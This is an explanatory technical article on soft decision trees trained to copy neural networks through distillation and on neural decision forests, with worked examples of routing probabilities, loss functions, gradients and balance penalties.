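# Soft decision trees and neural decision forests as students of neural networks

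## Decision trees, soft routing and learning from a teacher network

A decision tree makes a prediction through a branching series of tests. An input enters at the top node, called the root. Each inner node tests the input and sends it down one of two branches until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, which supplies the prediction. A soft decision tree replaces each yes-or-no answer with a probability, so every input goes down both branches of every node, weighted by these probabilities. Because the weights change smoothly, engineers can train the whole tree by gradient descent, the method they use for neural networks.

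Researchers have combined soft trees with neural networks in two main ways. In distillation, a soft tree (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained network (the teacher), in the hope of getting a model nearly as accurate as the network and as easy to read as a tree. In a neural decision forest, a set of soft trees trains together with a network that supplies their features.

### Hard trees and their paths

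In an ordinary, or hard, decision tree, each input follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. An example in the American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* sorts 150 iris flowers into three species from four measurements. The root tests whether the petal is at most 2.45 cm long. If it is, the tree classifies the flower as *Iris setosa*. If not, a second node tests whether the petal is at most 1.75 cm wide, and classifies the flower as *versicolor* if it is and *virginica* if it is wider. These two tests misclassify 4% of the flowers, and the tree does not use the other two measurements.

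The path through this tree explains each label. The tree labelled a flower with a petal 4.5 cm long and 1.5 cm wide as *versicolor* because the petal is longer than 2.45 cm and no wider than 1.75 cm. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, write that trees are easy to explain because a classification depends on a fairly short sequence of decisions, each based directly on the input. A short path can still give an accurate prediction. The same American Mathematical Society article describes a tree for heart-attack patients that Leo Breiman and his colleagues built from 19 recorded variables. It used three questions to identify the patients at risk of dying within 30 days, and it was more accurate than any other test known at the time.

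How easy a path is to read also depends on what each node tests. An axis-aligned split compares one input feature with a threshold, as both iris tests do. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of many features with a threshold. A person can still follow such a sum over a table's four columns, but on an image it may include hundreds of pixels. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) excludes oblique trees because they "can be less interpretable". *Learning Optimal Oblique Decision Trees with MaxSAT* makes the opposite case. When the true boundary between classes is diagonal, single-feature tests can approximate it only with a needlessly large tree, and a weighted sum of a few features may be easier to read. Both points seem right, and which kind of tree is easier to read probably depends on how many features each oblique split uses.

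### Why yes-or-no tests give no gradient

The standard way to build a hard tree is greedy. At each node, CART, the algorithm of Breiman and his colleagues, tries every feature and every useful threshold and keeps the split that most reduces the mixing of classes. One measure of mixing is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σp², where p is each class's share of the cases at the node and the sum runs over the classes. With three equally common species, the impurity at the root of the iris tree is 2/3. The petal-length test separates *setosa* from the other two species, which lowers the average impurity, weighted by group size, to 1/3. CART then repeats the search within each group but doesn't reconsider the root split, so the finished tree may not be the best one overall.

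Gradient descent would instead adjust every test at once, by moving each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the total error. This requires small changes in the parameters to change the error, and with a hard test they almost never do. Moving the iris threshold from 2.45 to 2.46 cm, for example, sends all 150 flowers down the same branches as before. The slope of the error is zero almost everywhere, and at the few thresholds where a flower changes sides, the error jumps and has no slope. Medina-Chico, Suárez and Lutsko (2001), in *Backpropagation in Decision Trees for Regression*, identified this as the obstacle to tuning a whole tree together and removed it by replacing the step with a smooth curve.

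### Soft routing

The usual curve is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. In Frosst and Hinton's version, a node with weights w and bias b sends the input x to the right with probability

p(x) = σ(β(w·x + b))

and to the left with probability 1 − p(x). The number β sets the steepness. As it grows the curve approaches a step, so a hard split is the limiting case of a soft one. If only one entry of w differs from zero the split is axis-aligned; otherwise it is oblique. Frosst and Hinton leave all the weights free, and their splits are therefore oblique.

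The path probability of a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on the way to it. Suppose both tests in the iris tree are softened with a steepness of 4 per centimetre. The flower from the earlier example lies 2.05 cm above the threshold at the root, so it goes right with probability σ(8.2), or about 0.9997. At the second node it lies 0.25 cm below the threshold, so it goes to the *virginica* side with probability σ(−1), or about 0.27. The path probabilities are then roughly 0.0003 for the *setosa* leaf, 0.73 for the *versicolor* leaf and 0.27 for the *virginica* leaf. Path probabilities sum to one for any input.

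*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) derives the gradient for a tree with a single node. The effect of shifting the threshold is proportional to the difference between the two leaves' outputs, multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is largest when p is one half and almost zero when p is near 0 or 1. The same flower can therefore help to adjust the petal-width test, where p(1 − p) is about 0.2, but has almost no influence on the root. Very steep nodes stop learning for the same reason.

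A leaf of a soft classification tree usually holds a probability for each class instead of a single label. This leaf distribution is learned in training and afterwards stays the same for every input. There are two common ways to turn the leaves into a prediction:

- The averaged readout takes the mean of all leaf distributions, weighted by path probability.
- The single-leaf readout takes the distribution of the most probable leaf and ignores the rest.

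Suppose the *versicolor* leaf gives its own species a probability of 0.9 and *virginica* 0.1, and the *virginica* leaf has these figures reversed. For our flower, the averaged readout gives *versicolor* a probability of 0.68, and the single-leaf readout gives it 0.9. Both readouts predict *versicolor* here, but their predictions can differ. If one leaf has path probability 0.4 and favours class A, while two others have 0.3 each and favour class B, the single-leaf readout predicts A and the averaged readout will tend to predict B.

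A prediction from a single leaf is much easier to explain than one averaged over all the leaves. In a full tree of depth 8, the path to one leaf passes through 8 inner nodes, while averaging involves all 255. Frosst and Hinton found averaging marginally more accurate, but they reported results from the single leaf because the explanation for an averaged prediction grows exponentially with depth.

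Choosing the most probable leaf can select a different leaf from running the tree as a hard one, which means taking the likelier branch at each node. Li, Song and colleagues (2022) distinguish these procedures in their survey of models that combine networks and trees. For example, a root might send an input left with probability 0.55, after which the left side splits evenly and the right side splits 0.9 to 0.1. Following the likelier branch leads left, to a leaf with path probability 0.275, but the most probable leaf is on the right, with 0.405. Finding it requires computing the probabilities of leaves on both sides, so some of the computation of soft routing remains even when the explanation shows only one path.

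### Where soft trees came from

Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, gave the first reason for soft splits, which was statistical. Every hard split leaves each part of the model with less data, which makes its estimates more variable. They let data points lie in several regions at once, so that neighbouring regions could share data. Their model, published in a journal in 1994, is a tree with small "gating" networks at the inner nodes and "expert" models at the leaves. The gating networks blend the experts' outputs from the leaves up to the root. Each expert computes its output from the input, whereas a leaf in a later soft tree often holds a fixed answer. Frosst and Hinton call a fixed-answer leaf a "bigot", an expert whose output does not depend on the data. Cinquin, Rukat and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Boosted Soft Trees*, add that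 training also differs, because the older model treats the assignment of inputs to leaves as a hidden variable and estimates it with the expectation maximisation algorithm.

A second line of work started from existing hard trees. In *Globally optimal fuzzy decision trees for classification and regression*, Suárez and Lutsko (1999) grew a tree with CART, gave each point a partial membership in every node, and trained the splits with a rule similar to backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network. They described the result as "remaining easily interpretable". But two years later, writing with Medina-Chico, they said that "some of the model interpretability is lost" because no single leaf was responsible for a prediction any longer.

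The name "soft decision tree" was in use by 2003, when Olaru applied it to fuzzy trees in her thesis, *Contributions to Automatic Learning*. Later work on gradient-trained trees often cites *Soft Decision Trees* (İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın, 2012), which grew a tree one node at a time and fitted each new sigmoid by gradient descent. The paper compared this soft tree with a hard tree on twenty data sets. On the ten regression problems, where the target is a number, the soft tree had the lower error six times and tied four times, always with fewer nodes. On the ten classification problems, it won three, lost two and tied five. The paper describes this as no overall significant difference, although its abstract claims significantly higher accuracy without qualification. The smaller node counts may not mean that the soft trees are simpler, because each soft node may weigh every feature and every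 input visits every node.

In this early work, researchers used soft routing for smoother fits, steadier estimates and joint training. They hoped to keep the trees readable, but none of these papers tested readability with readers.

### Learning from a teacher

Distillation has a separate origin. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil showed that a single small model trained on the outputs of a large ensemble could acquire much of what the ensemble had learned. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, generalised the method and gave it its present name. They suggested thinking of a network's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs rather than its particular weights. On that view, the student can have a quite different structure from the teacher, so a tree can be a network's student.

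A teacher network gives a probability to every class, while a label names only one, and even the small probabilities carry information. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times larger than the chance that it is a carrot. One handwritten 2 may resemble a 3 and another a 7. Both images have the same label, but the teacher gives them different probabilities, so a student trained on these "soft targets" learns something about how the classes relate.

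One difficulty is that a confident teacher's small probabilities may be too close to zero to affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the network's raw class scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

At a temperature of T = 1, scores of 10, 4 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.997, 0.002 and 0.0001. At T = 5, they give about 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11. The order is unchanged, but the second and third classes now have enough probability to affect training. At very high temperatures, the procedure amounts to matching the raw scores, as Caruana and his collaborators had done.

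On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when it learned from labels alone and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets. The smaller network had no other protection against overfitting, so part of the gain may come from soft targets reducing overfitting and not from the information in them. That explanation is harder to apply to another of Hinton and colleagues' experiments, in which they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one bias term, using the test set to choose its value, the student recognised 98.6% of the test 3s. Its knowledge of the digit could only have come from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

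Trees particularly need this extra information because, as Frosst and Hinton point out, a node low in the tree receives only a small fraction of the training data and easily overfits it. Soft targets make each example more informative. Where unlabelled data are plentiful, the teacher can also label new examples, which gives the lower nodes more training data.

A student trained to copy a teacher can be judged on both accuracy, the share of inputs on which it gives the true label, and fidelity, the share on which it gives the teacher's answer. Li and colleagues trace the use of fidelity in tree-building to TREPAN, an algorithm from the 1990s that chose splits to increase agreement with a trained network. A student's fidelity can differ from its accuracy. If a teacher is right on 95 of 100 inputs and a student on 90, they may agree on as many as 95, when the student repeats all the teacher's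 mistakes, or on as few as 85, when they never err on the same input. Accuracy will matter most to someone who deploys the tree in place of the network, while someone who reads the tree to understand the network needs fidelity. Even perfect agreement on answers would not establish that the two models reach them in the same way.

### A hierarchy of decisions

Frosst and Hinton wanted the tree to replace the deep network. They thought it wise to give up trying to understand a deep network through its individual hidden units. Each layer builds its features from those in the layer below, and the effect of any one unit depends on the activity of all the others in its layer. The network also relies on many weak regularities, some real and some accidents of the training sample, and nothing in it distinguishes the two kinds. They proposed expressing the same input-output function through hierarchical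 decisions instead of hierarchical features. Every node of the tree would then operate directly on the input, and a reader could inspect the weights of the nodes along a single path.

Whether the exchange is a good one depends on how much accuracy the soft tree loses relative to both its teacher and a hard tree, and on whether soft routing preserves the readability for which people chose trees. Silva and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that it does. A soft node weighs many features, whereas a hard node usually tests only one, and the soft node's sigmoid shifts gradually from one branch to the other without making a discrete decision.

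## How a soft tree is trained to copy a network

Frosst and Hinton's method starts with a trained network and a tree whose size the engineer has chosen. It trains every part of the tree at once by mini-batch gradient descent, which runs a small batch of examples through the tree, computes the error, adjusts all the parameters slightly and repeats with the next batch. Every split can change until training ends, unlike in CART.

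### The tree and its targets

A tree of depth D has 2^D − 1 inner nodes and 2^D leaves. Inner node i has a bias b_i and weights w_i, which Frosst and Hinton call a filter. It sends an input x to the right with probability p_i(x) = σ(β(w_i·x + b_i)). Leaf ℓ has a trainable score φ_ℓ(k) for each class k. The softmax function, which is the distillation formula with T = 1, turns these scores into the leaf's distribution Q_ℓ(k).

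Each leaf is a "bigot" that gives the same answer for every image, so any difference between the tree's predictions for two images must come from the routing. The routing also contains most of the parameters. For MNIST's 784-pixel images, a tree of depth 8 has about 200,000 parameters in its 255 filters and biases, and only 2,560 in its 256 leaves.

An engineer doesn't have to fix the tree's size in advance. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) grows soft trees that imitate doctors' treatment decisions. It starts with one inner node and two leaves, splits a leaf, trains the new parameters, and keeps the split only if it improves performance on held-out data. When no further split helps, it trains the whole tree together and prunes the branches with low path probability. This fits the tree's size to the task, but the many rounds of local training make the method slower.

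Frosst and Hinton use the network only to set the tree's training targets. In their MNIST experiment, each target combines the true label with the network's prediction, in proportions they do not give. If the two were weighted equally and the network gave an image of an 8 probabilities of 0.8 for "8" and 0.2 for "3", the target would be 0.9 for "8" and 0.1 for "3".

The usual measure of the mismatch between a target T and a predicted distribution Q is the cross-entropy, −Σ_k T_k log Q(k), where log is the natural logarithm. For a given T, it is smallest when Q equals T. Because cross-entropy is linear in T, training on the average of the label and the network's output is the same as training on the average of the two separate cross-entropies.

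The β in the nodes is an inverse temperature that acts on the student and does not change the targets, whereas the temperature T of ordinary distillation flattens the teacher's probabilities. Engineers who use T commonly also multiply the soft-target error by T² to keep its gradients about as large as those from the labels, as *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) explains. Frosst and Hinton's paper introduces β but mentions no distillation temperature.

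### An example with four leaves

For example, a tree of depth 2 that only has to tell 8s from 3s might receive an image whose target is 0.9 for "8". The root sends the image right with probability 0.8, its left child with probability 0.3, and its right child with probability 0.9. The leaf reached by going left twice therefore has a path probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the other three path probabilities follow in the same way. The last column of the table gives the cross-entropy between each leaf's distribution and the target.

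| Branches taken | Path probability | Leaf's probability for "8" | Cross-entropy with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.14 | 0.10 | 2.08 |
| left, right | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| right, left | 0.08 | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| right, right | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

The averaged readout for "8" is 0.014 + 0.036 + 0.024 + 0.684 = 0.758, and the single-leaf readout is 0.95. The single leaf is closer to the target here because the average gives 14% of its weight to a leaf where "8" has a probability near zero.

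### The loss

Frosst and Hinton describe their loss as the cross-entropy between each leaf and the target, weighted by the leaf's path probability. The formula they print is

L(x) = −log( Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_ℓ(k) )

where P_ℓ(x) is the path probability of leaf ℓ. This cannot be what they computed. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the quantity in the outer brackets is never positive either, and it has no real logarithm. In the example it is −0.66. Putting a minus sign inside the brackets would make matters worse, because the loss would then fall as the mismatch grew.

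Deleting the outer logarithm gives the loss that the paper describes in words:

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_ℓ(k)

For the example image, this is 0.14 × 2.08 + 0.06 × 0.55 + 0.08 × 1.12 + 0.72 × 0.35, or about 0.66. The lowest possible value is 0.325, the cross-entropy of the target with itself. Pace and colleagues, who follow Frosst and Hinton's design, write the loss in this form, with a single class as the target.

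Not everyone computes it this way. Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in the public code *Cascading Decision Tree*, average the leaf distributions first and then take the logarithm of the average. When the target is a single class, this is what remains of the printed formula after deleting the inner logarithm instead of the outer one. Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, averages the leaves' raw scores and converts them into probabilities only afterwards. Applied to the example, with the same target of 0.9, the three procedures give different losses:

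| Order of operations | Where it appears | Probability for "8" in training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of each leaf, then average | Frosst and Hinton (in words), Pace and colleagues | none computed | 0.66 |
| Average of leaf distributions, then cross-entropy | Ding and colleagues | 0.758 | 0.39 |
| Average of leaf scores, softmax, then cross-entropy | Yang | 0.854 | 0.33 |

The choice of loss affects how decisively the trained tree routes its inputs. With the leaf-by-leaf loss, every leaf must match the targets of the inputs that reach it, whatever the other leaves predict. For given leaves, this loss is a weighted average of fixed numbers, so it is lowest when all the weight goes to the best leaf, and training pushes each input towards a single path. If the loss applies to the averaged distribution, a permanent blend of leaves can be as good as a single leaf, or better. In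 the example, putting 92% of the weight on the 0.95 leaf and 8% on the 0.30 leaf gives an average of about 0.9, which matches the target, so the loss does not push the routing to become more decisive for this image.

The leaf-by-leaf loss should suit the single-leaf readout that Frosst and Hinton use, and the averaged loss should suit the averaged readout. Ding and colleagues' code trains on the averaged loss, but its scripts switch on an option to predict from the most probable leaf. A comment beside the option describes the average as more accurate. Some of that difference may come from the loss, since training on the average doesn't require any single leaf to be right by itself.

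### Why a one-sided node stops learning

With the leaf-by-leaf loss, the gradient at any node has much the same form as the one that Silva and colleagues derived for a tree with a single node. Let P_i(x) be the probability that the input reaches node i. Let C_right be the average cross-entropy of the leaves below the node's right branch, weighted by the chance of reaching each of them from there, and C_left the same average on the left. The part of the loss that depends on the node's routing is

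P_i(x) [p_i C_right + (1 − p_i) C_left]

Increasing p_i by a small amount changes this by P_i(x)(C_right − C_left) times that amount. The sigmoid's own slope with respect to the bias is βp_i(1 − p_i). Multiplying the two gives

∂L/∂b_i = β P_i(x) p_i(1 − p_i) (C_right − C_left)

The gradient for each filter weight is the same expression times the corresponding input feature, so a blank pixel leaves its weight unchanged.

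At the root of the example tree, C_left is 1.62 and C_right is 0.42. With β = 1, the gradient is 0.16 × (0.42 − 1.62), or about −0.19. Because the gradient is negative, gradient descent raises the bias and the weights of the bright pixels, so similar images will go right more often. This is correct because the right side has the better leaves for this image. Both children also learn from this image, but their gradients are smaller, about −0.06 each, partly because only a fraction of the image reaches them.

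Now suppose that the root sends the image left with probability 0.999. The leaves on the left are still much worse, so the difference in cross-entropy is as large as before, but p(1 − p) has fallen from 0.16 to 0.001. The gradient is therefore 160 times smaller, and training barely corrects the root's serious mistake. If the root sends every input left with this probability, the right half of the tree almost stops learning too, because every gradient there is multiplied by a path probability of at most 0.001. This includes the gradient for a leaf's score, P_ℓ(x)(Q_ℓ(k) − T_k), so a leaf that receives almost no weight hardly moves from its starting values.

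Frosst and Hinton found that, without a remedy, their trees tended to get stuck on plateaus where one or more inner nodes sent nearly all the probability to one side for every input. If the root does this, the tree's effective capacity is halved even though it still has all its filters.

A node that sends each input almost entirely to one side, but some inputs left and others right, does not have this fault. Its gradients are also small, but both of its subtrees receive data and can keep learning. Training therefore has to prevent nodes from sending nearly all inputs to the same side, while still letting them send each input almost entirely to one side.

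### What β does

Frosst and Hinton introduced β to avoid very soft decisions. Doubling it in the example doubles the input to every sigmoid. The probability of going right rises from 0.8 to 0.94 at the root and from 0.9 to 0.99 at the right child, and it falls from 0.3 to 0.16 at the left child. The path probabilities change as follows:

| Branches taken | Original β | Doubled β |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.14 | 0.050 |
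| left, right | 0.06 | 0.009 |
| right, left | 0.08 | 0.011 |
| right, right | 0.72 | 0.930 |

Doubling β moves the averaged readout from 0.758 to 0.897, much closer to the single leaf's 0.95, and lowers the loss from 0.66 to 0.44. It would have increased the loss if the tree had been sending the image the wrong way.

A larger β also makes a node learn faster from a narrow band of inputs near its boundary and very little from the rest, because the gradient includes the factor βp(1 − p). For an input on the boundary, where p is one half, doubling β from 1 to 2 raises this factor from 0.25 to 0.5. For the example image at the right child, the same change lowers it from 0.09 to 0.024.

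In principle β is redundant, because multiplying the filter and the bias by the same number would have the same effect on the routing. A tree with β = 1 can become as decisive as any other if its weights grow large enough. But β affects how decisive the tree is at the start and how fast training changes that. With plain gradient descent, each step changes the product of β and the weights β² times as much as it would with β = 1.

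Yang keeps β at 1. Ding and colleagues offer the same setting or a separate trainable β for each node, which lets some nodes become steep while others stay soft. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) uses a temperature, the inverse of β, and suggests a value of around 0.01 (β = 100) before converting a soft tree into a hard one. At β = 100, the factor βp(1 − p) is about 0.005 for an input where w·x + b is only 0.1, compared with 0.25 at β = 1. Starting training with β that high would bring back the problem of nodes that cannot learn, so it seems sensible to increase β gradually.

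### The balance penalty

Frosst and Hinton's remedy for one-sided nodes is a penalty that encourages each node to use both of its subtrees equally. For each inner node they compute the average share of incoming weight that goes right:

α_i = Σ_x P_i(x) p_i(x) / Σ_x P_i(x)

The sums run over the training examples. If one image reaches the node with path probability 0.8 and then goes right with probability 0.9, while another reaches it with probability 0.2 and goes right with probability 0.3, α is 0.78. An image that is unlikely to reach the node has little influence on the average.

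The penalty is the cross-entropy between an even split and the actual one, added up over the inner nodes:

C = −λ Σ_i [½ log α_i + ½ log(1 − α_i)]

The engineer sets the strength λ before training. A perfectly balanced node contributes 0.69λ, a node with α = 0.9 contributes 1.20λ, and one with α = 0.999 contributes 3.45λ.

The penalty can free a stuck node even though it also acts through the flat sigmoid, because it gets steeper at the same rate as the sigmoid gets flatter. Take a node that gives every input the same probability p. The slope of the penalty with respect to α is λ(p − ½)/(p(1 − p)), and the slope of α with respect to the bias is βp(1 − p). When these are multiplied, p(1 − p) cancels, so the slope of the penalty with respect to the bias is λβ(p − ½). At p = 0.999 this is about half of λβ, close to its maximum, while the ordinary gradient has almost disappeared.

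The balance penalty controls only the average, however. A node that sends half its inputs firmly left and half firmly right has α = 0.5, and so does a node that gives every input an even chance. The second node doesn't separate the inputs, but the penalty doesn't discourage it. Only the main loss, helped by a larger β, favours decisive routing. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) addresses this with two penalties. One compares the total weight that each leaf receives with an even distribution over all leaves. The other pushes each input's weights away from an even distribution, so that the input doesn't spread over many leaves.

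An even split between subtrees is a more plausible aim near the root than near the leaves. A node near the root handles many classes, so an even split is a reasonable guess at a useful one. A node just above the leaves may have only two classes left, perhaps with nine times as many 3s as 8s. The right split is then 90 to 10, and pushing the node towards an even one would send some 3s to the leaf for 8s. Frosst and Hinton got better test accuracy by making the penalty's strength proportional to 2^(−d), where d is the node's depth and the root has depth 0. In a depth-8 tree, the strength falls from λ at the root to λ/128 at the lowest inner nodes. Each level has twice as many nodes as the one above, at half the strength, so every level has the same total weight in the penalty.

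This differs from the penalty across leaves in *Deep Trees*. All leaves can receive equal weight only if every inner node is balanced, including the lowest ones, and Frosst and Hinton relaxed this requirement. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) keeps their penalty, with the 2^(−d) decay, for trees that learn a reward function from people's choices between two behaviours.

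### Running averages

A mini-batch gives a poor estimate of α for the lower nodes. If a batch has B examples and the tree is roughly balanced, a node at depth d receives a total weight of about B/2^d examples. *distill nn tree*, a public implementation in Keras, trains a depth-4 tree on MNIST in batches of four images, so each of its eight lowest inner nodes receives, on average, the weight of half an image per batch. A penalty computed from one batch alone would push the node left or right depending on which digits were in that batch.

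Frosst and Hinton keep an exponentially decaying running average of the branch probabilities over past batches. The averaging window grows exponentially with depth. If it doubles at each level, the estimate for every node uses about the same amount of data, because the longer window makes up for the smaller share of examples that reaches deeper nodes. They report "much better test accuracy" when they combine these windows with the weaker penalty at deeper nodes, but they give no figures for the tree without them.

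The running averages complicate the code. In *distill nn tree*, they make training depend on the batch size, which must divide the training set evenly. Ding and colleagues leave them out and compute the penalty separately for each batch, with the same 2^(−d) decay. One of their training scripts uses batches of 1,280, which would give each of the lowest inner nodes in a depth-4 tree about 160 examples. Running averages are probably unnecessary at that size, but they matter more for deep trees and small batches.

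### How the teacher can supply more data

Running averages steady the penalty but do not add any training examples. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images, so in a balanced tree of depth 8, each of the 128 lowest inner nodes receives the equivalent of about 470 images to fit 785 parameters. Each extra level halves the number of images per node, so the amount of data needed grows exponentially with depth. Giving each of the lowest nodes the equivalent of 60,000 images, as the root has, would take 7.7 million images.

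The teacher could quickly label a large number of images. Where no unlabelled images exist, Frosst and Hinton suggest generating inputs with a model that imitates the real data. The tree would also learn the teacher's mistakes, and the new inputs would have to resemble those the tree will receive in use. Frosst and Hinton only suggest using additional inputs, and the gains in their reported experiments come from soft targets.

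Control problems make this kind of data easy to produce, because the teacher generates new inputs by acting. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues trained a network to drive a simulated car out of a valley. The car's engine was too weak to climb the hill directly. They ran the network for 1,500 episodes and recorded the car's position and velocity and the action the network chose. After balancing the examples across the three possible actions, they had 167,085 for training soft trees of depths 2 to 9.

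Even with more data, the soft trees agreed with the network most often at depth 5. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that the deeper trees overfitted. But each node has only three parameters, two weights and a bias, and if the depth-9 tree were balanced, even its lowest inner nodes would receive about 650 examples each. Hard trees trained on the network's labels also kept improving with depth. It seems at least as likely that the deeper soft trees were harder to train, for instance because some nodes had come to send nearly every example down the same branch.

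### A recent implementation

*Soft Decision Tree classifier* (Shamir, December 2025) presents an implementation of Frosst and Hinton's tree in PyTorch, a neural network library. The implementation records the tree's parameters during training and draws the finished tree with the most heavily weighted features at each inner node, the split probabilities and the leaf scores. Training typically took 30 to 60 seconds on a graphics processor, while the other methods Shamir tested took at most a few seconds. Shamir describes no teacher network, so these trees presumably learned from labels alone.

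Shamir also built a variant with "short-term memory". Each node receives the outputs of its parent and grandparent along with the input, and an additional linear layer processes them all. A parent's output is a sigmoid of the input, so adding it to the child's weighted sum can bend a boundary that would otherwise be flat. But a reader can no longer understand the child's decision from its filter alone, because the same filter may send an input either way depending on the outputs of the parent and grandparent.

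Shamir compared the two designs on seven clinical data sets, using trees with a maximum depth of three. The measure was the area under the curve, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The variant and the plain soft tree had the same score to two decimal places on every data set, averaging 0.87. Trees this shallow have few nodes with a grandparent, so deeper trees would better test whether the memory helps.

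## How neural decision forests are trained together with their features

A distilled tree splits on raw pixels, which limits what any one node can detect. Instead, a network can compute the features while soft trees make the decisions, with both trained together on the true labels without a teacher network. *Deep Neural Decision Forests* (Kontschieder, Fiterau and colleagues, 2015) did this with deep image classifiers and won the Marr Prize, the best-paper award of the International Conference on Computer Vision.

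### One output unit for each split node

An image classifier usually ends with a softmax layer, which has one output unit per class. Kontschieder and colleagues removed this last layer from a convolutional network, which scans images with small learned filters. In its place they put one output unit for each split node of a forest. Unit n computes a number f_n(x), a weighted sum of features from the last hidden layer, and a sigmoid turns it into the probability of going right:

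p_n(x) = σ(f_n(x))

In the paper, the sigmoid gives the probability of going left, but the choice of left over right is arbitrary. A tree of depth 5 has 31 inner nodes, so ten such trees need 310 output units.

The routing function gives the path probability of each leaf:

P_ℓ(x) = Π_n p_n(x)^[ℓ lies right of n] · (1 − p_n(x))^[ℓ lies left of n]

A bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise, so only the nodes on the way to leaf ℓ affect the product. Each tree has fixed leaf distributions Q_ℓ, as before, and predicts with the averaged readout, which gives class y the probability

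M(x, y) = Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Q_ℓ(y)

and the forest takes the mean of its trees' predictions.

In a neural decision forest, all the nodes depend on the same network, so adjusting an early layer changes the function f_n at every node. In Frosst and Hinton's tree, each node has its own filter on the pixels, so changing one filter doesn't change the others.

### The gradient through the tree

The loss for an image with true class y is the log-loss of the averaged prediction, L = −log M(x, y). To find its gradient, let s_m be the share of M(x, y) that comes from leaves below node m. For a split node n, with s_left and s_right as the shares of its two subtrees, the gradient is

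∂L/∂f_n = p_n s_left − (1 − p_n) s_right

Because s_left and s_right sum to s_n, this equals p_n s_n − s_right. At the root, where s_n is 1, the gradient is the difference between the probability of going right and the share of the correct answer's probability that came from the right subtree.

In the four-leaf example from the previous section, suppose the image's true label is "8". The averaged readout for "8" was 0.758, of which 0.708 came from the right half of the tree, so s_right is 0.708 / 0.758, or about 0.93. The root sent the image right with probability 0.80, so the gradient is about 0.80 − 0.93 = −0.13. Gradient descent therefore raises f at the root, and similar images go right more often.

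One pass down the tree computes all the path probabilities, and one pass back up computes all the shares, since each node's share is the sum of its children's. For each network parameter, ordinary backpropagation then multiplies each ∂L/∂f_n by the derivative of f_n with respect to that parameter and adds up the results. This procedure doesn't depend on the kind of network, so Kontschieder and colleagues could attach forests to existing designs.

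### Fitting the leaves without a learning rate

Frosst and Hinton train the leaves by gradient descent, together with the rest of the tree. Kontschieder and colleagues alternate between training the leaves and training the network. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), they hold the network fixed and solve for the best leaf distributions. Then they hold the leaves fixed and adjust the network, one mini-batch at a time.

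The leaf problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. With the routing fixed, the path probabilities are constants, and M(x, y) is a weighted sum of leaf probabilities. The negative logarithm of such a sum is convex, and so is the total over all images. The permitted leaf distributions, whose entries are non-negative and add up to one, also form a convex set. Optimizing the network has no such guarantee, so training as a whole can still end in a poor solution.

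The leaf update is

new Q_ℓ(k) = (1/Z_ℓ) Σ_{x with label k} P_ℓ(x) Q_ℓ(k) / M(x, k)

where Z_ℓ makes the new distribution add up to one. Each term in the sum is the share of an image's correct-class probability that came through leaf ℓ. If these shares add up to 45 over all the 8s and to 5 over all the 3s, with nothing from other digits, the leaf's new distribution is 0.9 for "8" and 0.1 for "3". There is no step size to choose. In a supplement, Kontschieder and colleagues prove that every update lowers the loss until the leaves stop changing. They start from uniform leaves and found 20 updates enough in all their experiments.

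"Deep Neural Decision Forests" uses the whole training set to estimate the leaves' predictions where possible, because badly estimated leaves greatly harm the final prediction. For a forest, it updates each tree's leaves separately and picks one tree at random for each mini-batch to train the network. The paper likens this to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting.

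In *Label Distribution Learning Forests*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2017) explain why the leaf update cannot increase the loss. They use Jensen's inequality to derive an upper bound that equals the loss at the current leaf values. The update then chooses the leaf values that minimize this bound, and the loss at those values is no higher than the bound. Their derivation also covers targets that are distributions, such as the spread of viewers' ratings for a film. A teacher's soft targets are distributions too, so such a forest could in principle be a student, though Shen and colleagues did not try this.

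They did find that the 2015 procedure of training one random tree per batch made a forest do worse than a single tree, both on film ratings and on estimating age from photographs of faces. When they averaged the losses of all the trees and let nodes in different trees share output units, adding trees helped, although by less and less. Adding depth eventually hurt. On the film ratings, the divergence between predicted and true distributions rose from 0.083 with trees of depth 9 to 0.116 with trees of depth 18.

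### How this loss differs from the distillation loss

Frosst and Hinton's loss scores each leaf separately and then averages the scores, whereas the forest's loss averages the leaves first. Jensen's inequality also relates these two quantities. For an image with true class y,

−log Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Q_ℓ(y) ≤ −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) log Q_ℓ(y)

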